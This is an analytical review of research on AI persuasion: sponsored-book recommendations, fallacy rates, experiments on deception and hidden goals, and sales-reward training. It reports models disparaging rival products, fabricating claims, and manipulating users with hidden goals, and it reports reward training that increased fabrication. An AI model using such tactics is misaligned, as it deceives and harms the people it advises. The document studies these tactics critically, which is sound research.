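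Models discouraged readers from choosing the other books. They attached caveats or warnings to these books 55 percentage points more often, and gave them flat, unappealing descriptions 42 points more often. The other three strategies for discouraging a choice were comparing the book unfavourably with another recommended book, making an unverifiable claim that readers disliked it, and criticising it in a demonstrably false way. The eleventh strategy, presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality, appeared when books carried a label. The label otherwise hardly changed how the models sold books.

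The sponsored books were chosen at random, so these gaps cannot reflect real differences between the books. They might partly reflect the labelling, because the models that did it could see which book was sponsored, although they were told to ignore this. But sponsored books also got descriptions that were 67 words longer on average, and counting words takes no judgement.

Under concealment, the gap for matching a book to the reader's tastes fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap for caveats from 55 to 38. The gap for flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, presumably because the models had to keep the descriptions similar in length.

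### Which strategies went with a sale

Did people choose the sponsored book because of the praise or because of the caveats about its rivals? Salvi and colleagues looked for an answer with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate step, here the strategies. For every conversation, they measured how unequally the model had used each strategy. The measure for caveats, for example, is 0 if sponsored and other books got them equally often, and 1 if every other book got one and no sponsored book did. They then fitted this equation to all the conversations at once:

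P(sponsored book chosen) = a + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁ + adjustments for the condition and the language model

Each Δ is the inequality for one strategy. Each β estimates how much the probability of a sponsored choice rises when that inequality goes from 0 to 1 and the other ten stay the same.

Caveats about rival books had the largest reliable coefficient, 20.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 31.0). Flat descriptions of rivals came next with 18.9 points (7.7 to 30.0), followed by matching the sponsored book to the reader's tastes with 11.8 (3.8 to 19.8). None of the other eight strategies was significantly associated with the choice. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models influenced choices more by diminishing the alternatives than by overselling the sponsored book.

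The near-universal praise was among those eight, with an estimate of −8.0 points and an interval from −22.4 to 6.5. Praise may still influence choices, but the models praised almost every sponsored book and very few others, so there were hardly any conversations without this imbalance to compare against.

The analysis also partly explains why concealment reduced sales. Concealed persuasion did 20.5 points worse than plain persuasion. The difference shrank to 8.8 points when the researchers controlled for the eleven strategies, and to less than 2 points when they also controlled for features of the wording such as length and confident tone.

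These coefficients are associations, and they may overstate what the strategies caused. The second experiment randomly assigned participants to a model with instructions to conceal or to one whose sponsored books were labeled, so the different set-ups made those models sell differently. But the number of caveats was not randomly assigned; it depended on how the model responded in each conversation. Suppose a reader asks for a romance set in Lisbon, and only one of the five books, the sponsored one, is set there. The model truthfully warns that the others are set elsewhere, and the reader picks the Lisbon book. The caveats accompany the sale, but the reader would have chosen that book without them. Measuring the effect of caveats would take an experiment that randomly assigned which conversations included them.

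### Which strategies are fallacies?

Salvi and colleagues grouped the strategies by what they do for a book and did not ask which of them are bad arguments. This report therefore sorts them itself, and parts of its sorting are open to dispute. Each strategy is placed in the category that best fits its definition and examples in the researchers' codebook: a fallacy stated in the text, a false premise, an omission that a reader can detect only by comparing the descriptions, or no argument.

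| Strategy | Example from the codebook | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | "An absolute masterpiece" | No argument |
| Popularity as a reason to read | "readers can't stop recommending it" | Stated fallacy, in some cases |
| Match with the reader's tastes | "exactly the kind of slow-burn romance you described" | Omission |
| Unverifiable praise from others | "Critics consider this a must-read" | False premise, if untrue |
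| False praise | A rating of 3.6 presented as 4.5 | False premise |
| Sponsorship as a mark of quality | "This book is sponsored because of its outstanding reception" | False premise |
| Caveats and warnings | "it has its moments, but it's not for everyone" | Omission |
| Flat description | "A collection of cosmic horror short stories" | Omission |
| Unfavourable comparison | "this one is much slower-paced" | Omission |
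| Unverifiable criticism from others | "readers often find the middle section drags" | False premise, if untrue |
| False criticism | A rating of 4.6 presented as "mixed reviews" | False premise |

Appeals to popularity are the claims most likely to be fallacious, but whether they are depends on the conclusion they support. Readers' recommendations, like customer ratings, are decent evidence that a book is enjoyable, but a much weaker reason to choose it over the other four. The whole catalogue came from two lists of the decade's best books on the reader-review site Goodreads, so the other four were mostly popular too, and a quality that all the books share is no reason to prefer one of them. The researchers counted popularity claims regardless of whether the inference was good, so the number of fallacies among them is unknown.

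When a model recommends a book because it matches the reader's tastes, it gives a reason, and often a good one, unlike the personalised recommendations that Lieto counts as fallacious. A reader who asked for a slow-burn romance should probably consider a book that is one. A comparison based on something superficial, such as a similar title, would be a fallacy. But the models used this strategy 65 points more often for books that, on average, suited the reader no better than the rest, so their main fault was not mentioning how well the other books matched.

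A caveat can be a sound argument too. If a novel is slow and you wanted a thriller, you have a reason to skip it. The chatbot is unfair because it omits caveats about the sponsored book, which presumably had as many drawbacks as its rivals. One-sided caveats may also mislead more than a seller's ordinary silence. A chatbot that has pointed out flaws in four books seems to mention flaws whenever there are any, so its silence about the fifth looks like evidence that the fifth has none. The customer supplies this argument from ignorance, as the misled chair buyer did, so a tool that looked for fallacies in the chatbot's sentences would find none.

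Flat descriptions could equally be classed as "no argument". In one codebook example, a novel "explores a future New York adapted to rising sea levels", which is true but gives no reason to read or avoid the book. The description belongs with the omissions because it steers people only by being dull next to an enthusiastic paragraph about something else. An unfavourable comparison does give a reason, which may be sound, but it leaves out whatever the criticised book does better.

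"Critics consider this a must-read" is an appeal to expert opinion that fails Walton's questions about who the experts are and what exactly they said. A tool could usefully point this out to the shopper. The argument would still be reasonable if several serious critics had praised the book, so the most important question is whether they did. The researchers' label means only that the catalogue neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. A language model may well have learned from real reviews in its training, so some of these statements were probably true.

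The experiment assigned sponsorship to books at random, so the claim that a book is sponsored because of its outstanding reception is false, though it would be a reason to buy the book if it were true. The shorter argument "it's sponsored, so you know it's good" would be an explicit fallacy, since paid promotion is almost no evidence of quality.

By this classification, the three strategies with a significant link to sales all work by omission, and none is mainly a fallacy. A detector that checked one description at a time could catch some of the popularity claims, which appeared in at least a third of the sponsored descriptions under plain persuasion. Detecting the lopsided caveats would require comparing all five descriptions, and judging whether those caveats were fair would require information about the books.

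### How often do models argue badly?

The e-book researchers did not count fallacies, so the closest evidence on how often they occur comes from models that were persuading or justifying in other settings. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations in which people brought everyday questions to five models. They had one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the persuasion techniques in all the replies. They found an appeal to logic in 68.9% of the models' replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human answers to the same questions on Reddit. They also found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, but their list of techniques includes encouragement, which is hard to avoid when giving advice. An appeal to logic can also be sound, so these figures show how often an argumentation tool would have material to examine, not how often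 the models argued badly.

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues estimate how often language models use fallacies when they try to persuade each other. They had copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, debate in pairs whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. One model argued for its opinion, and the other decided whether to change its own. An automatic classifier labelled between 15.6% and 26.8% of the persuaders' statements as fallacious, depending on the model, the wording of the question and the initial spread of opinions. The most common types included irrelevant reasons and appeals to authority.

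That figure of about a fifth depends heavily on the classifier. The detector in the earlier example, which caught 80% of fallacies and wrongly flagged 10% of sound arguments, would flag a fifth of all statements if 14% were fallacious. A detector that wrongly flagged 20% of sound arguments would flag a fifth of all statements even if none were fallacious. The set-up may also have encouraged bad arguments, since the models had to keep finding new arguments on a question that no fact can settle.

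In *The Fallacy of Explainable Generative AI*, Musi and Palmieri found far fewer fallacies. They asked GPT-4 to choose between two job candidates, and between two loan applicants, and to justify each choice in three sentences. They ran each task 30 times and judged every justification by hand, counting it as fallacious if it failed the critical questions for its argument scheme. About two of the 30 hiring justifications (6%) were fallacious, and none of the loan justifications were. One of the fallacies was an analogy between a candidate's work on chatbots and the advertised job, which also required working with images.

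This was a pilot study, and with 30 runs, even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. GPT-4 was also explaining a decision rather than selling anything. When the researchers gave it only the applicants' names, it refused to choose in 74% of the hiring runs and 43% of the loan runs. In a later talk with the same title, Musi and Palmieri reported that a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, produced no fewer fallacies than GPT-4 and always chose someone, even when given only the names. It defended one choice by likening the candidate's experience to the training of a "seasoned athlete", an analogy that illustrates the claim but doesn't support it.

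Musi and Palmieri also counted what they call hallucinations, meaning statements that contradicted the applicants' data or made no sense, and justifications that used a different kind of reasoning from the one stated. When GPT-4 had the applicants' details, hallucinations appeared in 23% of its hiring justifications and 7% of its loan justifications. They outnumbered fallacies in both tasks, so a fact-checker might help a shopper given similar advice more than a fallacy detector would.

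## Whether bad arguments persuade better than good ones

If bad arguments persuade better than good ones, fallacies could account for much of what chatbots sell even if they are rare in what chatbots write. Lieto starts from a definition of fallacies as arguments that are invalid but plausible, and therefore persuasive. This definition suggests that bad arguments persuade better, but it doesn't establish that they do. An experiment that compares a fallacy with no argument can show that the fallacy has some effect, but a sound argument for the same product might have had a larger one. Researchers have to compare the two to find out whether sellers gain anything by arguing badly.

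### A shop, a news magazine and a robot

The oldest evidence compares the use of persuasive techniques only with their absence. Lieto reviews three studies in which researchers recorded people's choices first without any technique and then with several.

| Setting | People | Techniques that had an effect | Technique that had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop selling books | 26 | Emphasis, personalised recommendations, irrelevant authorities | "Best seller" |
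| Online magazine of the University of Turin | 20,933 | Framing, especially in terms of loss | "The most popular news is..." |
| Virtual robot arguing for COVID-19 rules and vaccination | 63 | Irrelevant authorities, framing | "The majority of people think..." |

Framing means wording a choice so that people see it in a particular way, for example as a chance to avoid a loss. It can persuade people without any argument, so its success is weak evidence about whether fallacies persuade.

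In the shop, the techniques influenced people in almost half of the cases, and emphasis worked best, but 26 participants are too few to rank the techniques reliably. Nobody picked a book presented as a best seller, and a couple of participants said afterwards that knowing what others had bought was useless to them. With 26 participants, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. If a shop offers ten books, each has a 10% chance of being picked at random, so the best-seller badge may have had no effect, or a modest one that such a small study would miss.

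The robot study has a similar weakness. An experiment that split 63 people into two equal groups would detect a rise in agreement from 40% to 60% only about a third of the time. The news study is large enough, but its users were clicking on free stories, which takes very little commitment. The best reason to believe that appeals to popularity are weak is that all three studies suggest it, including the e-book experiment, in which popularity claims had no significant link with sales.

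### Facts, stories and reward models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared methods of persuasion on a far larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between participants whom a model had tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

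The researchers instructed each model to follow one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The facts prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could, a gain of 27%. A prompt to stress that other people agree, the nearest thing to an appeal to popularity, was less effective than the facts prompt.

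Post-training (further training of an already capable model) made models up to 51% more persuasive. The most effective method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, but commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Giving the system a participant's opinions, and in some versions their age, education and politics, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one.

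The successful methods also produced more fact-checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation between the experimental conditions. But the strength of the link is uncertain. Across the eight prompts, the correlation was 0.76, with a confidence interval from 0.05 (almost no relationship) to 0.99 (almost perfect).

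Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time under the facts prompt and 78% under the other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the models made 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the models averaged fewer than 6 claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

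The models' false claims seem to have added about as much to their persuasiveness as their true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. They also told one model to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weaker evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

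The researchers did not check whether the claims supported the conclusion. "The Alder chair has an adjustable lumbar support" and "the Alder ships to forty countries" can both be checked and may both be true, but only the first gives someone with a bad back a reason to buy the chair. The experiments therefore show that facts, or statements that sound like facts, persuade better than stories and moral appeals, but not how many of those facts came in bad arguments.

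### Deceptive messages against factual ones

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing bad arguments with good ones. They analysed 3,360 persuasive texts by language models and sorted the tricks in them into eight strategies. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote new messages of 250 to 300 words, each built around one strategy, along with factual messages that used none. Many people had no firm opinion on the topics, which included lab-grown meat and drone registration.

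Each of the 602 participants saw messages that used only one strategy, so about 60 people saw each strategy. They read ten messages, five supporting their initial view and five opposing it, and rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after each one. The table's third column groups the strategies by what is wrong with the argument, which differs from the researchers' own grouping.

| Strategy | What the message does | Main fault | Reported as beating the factual message |
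|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or picks out convenient ones | False premise or omission | Yes |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Tells opponents to prove the claim false | Fallacy | Yes |
| Logical fallacies | Gives premises that only seem to support the conclusion | Fallacy | No |
| Topic manipulation | Distorts the opposing view or attacks the people who hold it | Fallacy | No |
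| Authority misuse | Invents endorsements or cites experts in the wrong field | False premise or fallacy | No |
| Appeal to social norms | Relies on majority opinion or tradition | Fallacy, in many cases | No |
| Emotional manipulation | Stirs up fear, pity or hope | Often no argument | No |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors | Selective emphasis | No |

Both successes came when the message opposed the reader's view. Information manipulation moved readers towards the message in 69.7% of those cases and uncertainty exploitation did so in 57.3%, compared with 39.7% for authority misuse. A message that combined three strategies did no better than the strongest single one.

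The most effective messages relied mainly on false or selectively chosen facts, and most of the fallacious ones were not demonstrably more persuasive than the truth. The exception is the demand to be proved wrong, a form of the argument from ignorance. In one example, the side effects of banning petrol cars are dismissed as speculation, and readers are asked whether there is time to wait for perfect electric cars. This may work because readers can't disprove a prediction.

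The result for authority differs from Lieto's, probably because the baselines differ. Citing an irrelevant expert may well be more persuasive than giving no reason, as in the shop and the robot study, but no more persuasive than making a factual case.

With 60 people per strategy, the study could have missed a modest difference in persuasiveness between fallacies and facts, in either direction. The messages also differed in more than their logic. Claude wrote each kind from scratch, so a fallacious message about drones had no counterpart that made the same appeal soundly. Participants also read only one message per topic, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that appeals to emotion and authority need longer contact to take effect.

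Knowledge and careful thinking protected readers against different strategies. People who knew more about a topic were harder to persuade with manipulated information or uncertainty. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, were better at resisting topic manipulation and loaded framing. This makes sense, because readers can notice a change of subject by thinking carefully, but they need prior knowledge to tell whether a claimed rate of counterfeit medicines is true. The results also suggest that Lieto's explanation, that persuasive techniques exploit fast and automatic thinking, covers only some of the strategies.

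Spotting the false fact did not always stop the message from influencing people. In interviews with ten further participants, one person called a statistic "too absurdly high" but still thought the situation it described was possible. Another, who had been firmly against a ban on petrol cars, doubted the figures in the message but still moved to neutral. A fact-checker that struck out those figures might not have undone the message's effect on either person.

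### A shopping adviser with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions, either about purchases or about emotional troubles such as a quarrel with a friend. The purchases were a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a website for buying clothes. For each purchase, participants saw four unbranded options. One suited the imaginary buyer. The others were a product that resembled an online scam, one that was over budget and had features the buyer didn't need, and one that was cheap at first but required a subscription.

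Participants rated the options, talked to one of three kinds of GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral assistant tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular bad option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, including guilt trips, urgency and fabricated information.

| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a bad option | Purchases: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a bad option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
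|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these choices. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to do harm, which is right if they mean that nobody has to supply the tactics. But the second assistant also had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, so it may well have found the same tactics without a list.

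Even the assistant with the list seldom used the tactics that a fact-checker or fallacy detector would look for first. In the shopping conversations, 3.9% of its responses used fabricated information and 3.0% used urgency. Its most common tactics were pleasure induction (29.8%), which means making a choice sound enjoyable, and diversion (23.1%), which may involve either an irrelevant argument or a change of subject.

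Each group had only about 40 people, and they were spending imaginary money on someone else's behalf. Real buyers would probably take more care over a product with almost no reviews, and they could also look it up.

### Evidence, or something that looks like it

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, thinks that people persuaded by a chatbot are responding to reasons, and takes the success of the facts prompt as good news for human rationality. On this view, models have no magic words. They persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and these matter more than the tricks that psychologists have studied for decades. Stafford expects that if models start to push lies, people will learn to distrust them and stop being persuaded. Stafford compares models to books, which anyone has been able to fill with lies for thousands of years.

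A gloomier reading is that people respond to many claims because they look like evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. The study compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The models were more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and tied with debaters who had practised against it.

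Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Stafford's safeguard therefore did not work within a conversation. It might still work over months, if people learn from other sources that a chatbot has misled them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) likewise reports that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of news headlines more than honest ones did.

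These findings raise a worry about honesty, but they don't show that the listeners reasoned badly. If people can't check a claim and have no particular reason to doubt it, a false claim ought to persuade them as much as a true one. Stafford can therefore accept that false claims persuade and still hold that people respond to evidence.

The number of claims is a more serious difficulty. A long list of good points is evidence for a product if the adviser could not have written such a list for a worse one, but a language model usually could. In the 2025 experiments, models found supporting claims for both left-wing and right-wing positions. When a model could have written as long a list for a worse product, the shopper learns nothing about the product's quality from the length of the list, although they may learn a good deal from individual points on it. A shopper who concludes that a chair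 must be good because there is so much to be said for it commits a fallacy that is not in the chatbot's text.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Stafford's view fits the first two explanations, and the gloomy view fits the third.

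There are a few hints in Stafford's favour. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so people were not responding to length alone. Five to ten months later, the models had kept 14% of their original effect and human persuaders 5%, whereas the models' effect should have faded faster if they had merely overwhelmed their listeners. These percentages are rough, because the models' remaining effect was only 1.9 points and the humans' was no longer distinguishable from zero. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a hint on each side. A model instructed to be accurate lost about two thirds of its power to promote conspiracy theories, but it still misled some people with true facts.

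A better test would vary the relevance of the reasons. Suppose a chatbot recommends the Alder chair to people with bad backs and gives three good reasons. A second group gets the same three reasons and nine more about backs. A third group gets the original three and nine true but irrelevant facts, such as the forty countries. The irrelevant facts should add almost nothing if people weigh evidence, but should help the sale nearly as much as the relevant ones if people just count reasons. A fourth group could get the original three and nine relevant falsehoods, to test whether buyers can detect false claims. None of the experiments described above separated the number of reasons from their relevance in this way.

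### From opinions to purchases

Even clear findings about political opinions might not apply to shopping, because changing someone's opinion and getting them to act can require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which models asked people to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. In both experiments, the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, but with only 15 conditions in the first and 8 in the second, the analysis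 could have missed a moderate link.

This gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot with more facts will sell more chairs, but facts about an issue differ from facts about what an action will achieve. In the last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and told them what a donation would accomplish. They gave 21 pence more than a control group. Professional fundraisers, whose firm had collected for that charity for seven years, raised about 7 pence more than the control group. Product facts are more like the second kind, since they tell buyers what they will get for their money. But the model used only one strategy, so the experiment can't show that the facts raised the money.

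Timing also favours the seller. Political persuasion that fades within months may have no effect by election day, whereas a shop needs it to last only until the customer has paid, or ideally until the returns period ends. Stafford also relies on people hearing the other side, as they do in an election campaign, but nobody argues for a competitor's product in a shop's own chat window.

Buyers have one advantage over voters: they often find out whether they were misled. This protects them better with a chair, which they can feel is uncomfortable, than with a food supplement, whose effects they may never be able to judge. It also protects them better on the second purchase than on the first.

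Of these studies, the e-book experiment is the closest to an actual sale. Caveats and dull descriptions attached to the other books had the strongest link with sales. Neither makes a claim in favour of the sponsored book, so an account of persuasion that counts the arguments for a product, good or bad, would miss both.

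## How to build a persuasive system that argues fairly

The developer of a sales chatbot may want it to win customers with good reasons. The obvious way to make a chatbot persuasive works against this, because it rewards the chatbot for results regardless of how it gets them.

### What a reward for sales teaches

Suppose the makers of the Alder's chatbot train it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and becomes more likely to give those that earned a reward. The reward is 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise. In a thousand conversations, the chatbot mentions the chair's adjustable lumbar support, and 200 customers buy. In another thousand, it invents a clinical trial, and 250 buy. Training will then favour the invented trial. If both approaches had sold 200 chairs, they would have earned the same reward, and nothing would have pushed the chatbot back towards the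 truth. Inventing a trial is also easier, because the chatbot can do it for any chair, while lumbar support helps sell only the chairs that have it.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated a market in which two small open models wrote competing pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the pitch they preferred, and El and Zou trained each model on its winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the customers' comments. Another model then checked the pitches against the product descriptions.

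| Model and training | Wins against its untrained version | Pitches that misrepresent the product, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increase was about half a percentage point at most, and it was largest for Qwen, whose sales barely rose. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The sales gain seems real, since people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

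Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with reinforcement learning. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey because each trial has a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence easy to recognise. One of two small models played the prosecutor, and a larger model played the juror. The prosecutor was rewarded mainly for raising the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt over three rounds. When the juror's belief started at 10%, the smaller prosecutor model raised it by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also increased when the trained models played a house seller and a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

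The researchers examined 8,800 of these conversations to see which strategies the reward favoured. They correlated each of 42 strategies with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the case and the set-up. Misrepresentation, false information and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the strategies most strongly correlated with success. Logical appeals also correlated with success. So the reward did not favour dishonesty in itself, but it gave the model no reason to choose an honest argument over an equally effective dishonest one.

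These are correlations, and a human juror might react differently. But accuracy also tended to fall as persuasion rose in the political experiments, which had human listeners. Falsehoods and pressure were the strategies that grew most in the Old Bailey trials, and a fallacy detector would mostly miss them.

### One sentence about a vaccine

Before changing the reward, the makers have to decide what counts as cheating. The main ethical tests give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to have a flu vaccination, and a clinic's chatbot truthfully tells her, "Most people your age here have already had theirs."

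This is a poor argument. If all those people had the vaccine without trouble, that is some evidence that it is safe, but the chatbot hasn't said that they did. And if the vaccine also stops flu from spreading, high uptake makes the woman less likely to catch flu, which slightly weakens her reason for getting vaccinated.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander published eight principles for makers of persuasive technology in 1999, and *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems*, by Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, treats them as the classic reference. The makers' motives and intended outcome must be ones that would be acceptable if the persuasion were done without the technology, and the makers must take responsibility for every result they could reasonably have predicted. They must respect users' privacy as much as their own and be especially careful about passing personal information to others.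 They should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except when disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The technology must not misinform people, even for their own good, as a bathroom scale would if it understated a teenage girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder. Finally, under a "golden rule", makers should never try to persuade anyone of something they wouldn't consent to be persuaded of themselves.

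The clinic's sentence does well on this test. Vaccination is a good aim, the sentence is true, and the clinic's staff would presumably agree to be persuaded to have the vaccine. The only difficulty is disclosure, because the chatbot doesn't say that it mentioned other people to get her to copy them. The exception may excuse this. Stock and colleagues cite research in which telling people about an influence strategy made it less likely to work, so a clinic could argue that openness would defeat a good purpose. That seems too generous, since it excuses methods that depend on people not noticing them. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander accept that a method can be unethical, and give playing on exaggerated fears as an example, but none of their principles requires a true statement to be a good reason as well. The golden rule would be more demanding if the makers had to be willing to be persuaded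 in this way.

In 2005, Guerini and Stock proposed a model for ethical persuasive agents. They later worked with Pianesi on judging a persuader's words separately from the action they are meant to bring about. For *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (2014), the three asked 124 Italian students to judge persuasive messages in emergencies involving a runaway trolley. In one, a voice on an intercom urges a man called Alex to push a large man off a footbridge, which will kill him but save five others. Across the emergencies, 57% of responses accepted a plain argument. Acceptance fell to 37% when the message added that Alex would become a hero, and to 24% when it added that he would otherwise feel guilty for life. In 55% of responses, it was acceptable to lie that the fall could not kill the man. It made no detectable difference whether the voice belonged to a stationmaster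 or a computer.

A second study, of 237 Americans, largely confirmed these results. 81% of participants agreed that persuasion by machines is morally unacceptable, but this attitude did not affect how they judged the specific messages.

Neither study included an appeal to popularity. But the emotional messages contained the whole plain argument plus one extra remark, so the remark alone made them less acceptable. If an appeal to popularity has the same effect, the clinic should give its medical reasons and not mention other patients. People's tolerance of lying is a poor guide for a clinic, partly because what most people accept may still be wrong. Stock and colleagues suggest that people accepted the lie because the liar takes on all the responsibility, but a patient has to live with a decision she made on false information.

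Stock and colleagues raise a harder problem, in which a more honest argument leads to a worse action. They ask whether a system should lie about a fine to make someone take polluting waste to a distant depot, or argue honestly for leaving it, clearly labelled, in the building's basement. Likewise, the clinic's sentence might get the woman vaccinated today, while honest reasons might only get her to talk to a nurse. Judging the words and the action separately doesn't settle which to choose, but it stops the system's makers from counting a good result as proof that the words were fair.

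Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about what was affecting them. One method the paper mentions is the "bandwagon effect", which means telling people what others have decided in order to trigger their tendency to conform.

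The woman can read the clinic's sentence and ask herself whether she cares what others do, but she can't see why the chatbot said it. If the chatbot gives everyone the local vaccination rate, the influence is fairly open. If it chose the sentence because it inferred from her messages that she hates to stand out, it is covertly exploiting a weakness, and the same sentence becomes manipulative. A tool that reads only the conversation can't tell the two cases apart.

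Even then, Susser and colleagues would not automatically condemn the clinic, because they think a large enough benefit can justify manipulation's harm to a person's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. The woman may have followed the crowd and still have acted on her own wish to stay healthy, but that doesn't make the sentence a better reason.

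### Opening with a quick appeal

Lieto thinks that a system with a good cause may need to begin with appeals of this kind. When Lieto asked ChatGPT how to persuade people who rejected COVID-19 rules and vaccines, ChatGPT offered only scientific arguments, which Lieto expects to fail with people who are sceptical or highly polarised. Lieto therefore proposes that the system open with an appeal that people process automatically, such as a familiar name or a well-chosen framing, and gradually move on to reasoned arguments. The opening appeal allows time for slower, more deliberate thinking to start.

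Lieto would also use the method to respond to unethical persuasion. A program would detect a persuasive technique and check whether a higher purpose, such as helping someone stop smoking, justified it. If not, the program would reply in the same two steps.

The case for the proposal is that quick appeals take little effort to process, and that appeals to irrelevant authorities and framing had some effect in the robot study about vaccination. Lieto concedes that such techniques don't seem enough to change attitudes for long, which is a reason for the second step. Lieto also cites studies of echo chambers, in which repeated exposure to other viewpoints made opinions less extreme, and of recommendations, in which people resisted new viewpoints at first but became more open to them with gradual exposure. These findings support gradual exposure more than the use of fallacies, because a system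 can also introduce new viewpoints gradually with good arguments.

Lieto's own results also count against opening with popularity, which had no effect in any of the three studies. The claim that rational arguments have "no chance" with polarised people is too strong. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts of an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Surveys had found that beliefs changed, but in the transcripts resistance was central among the participants most invested in a theory. Some called the chatbot naive, and one objected to its trust in official sources. Lieto is therefore right that facts often fail with committed believers, but someone who thinks a chatbot is naive is also unlikely to be persuaded by its appeal to popularity.

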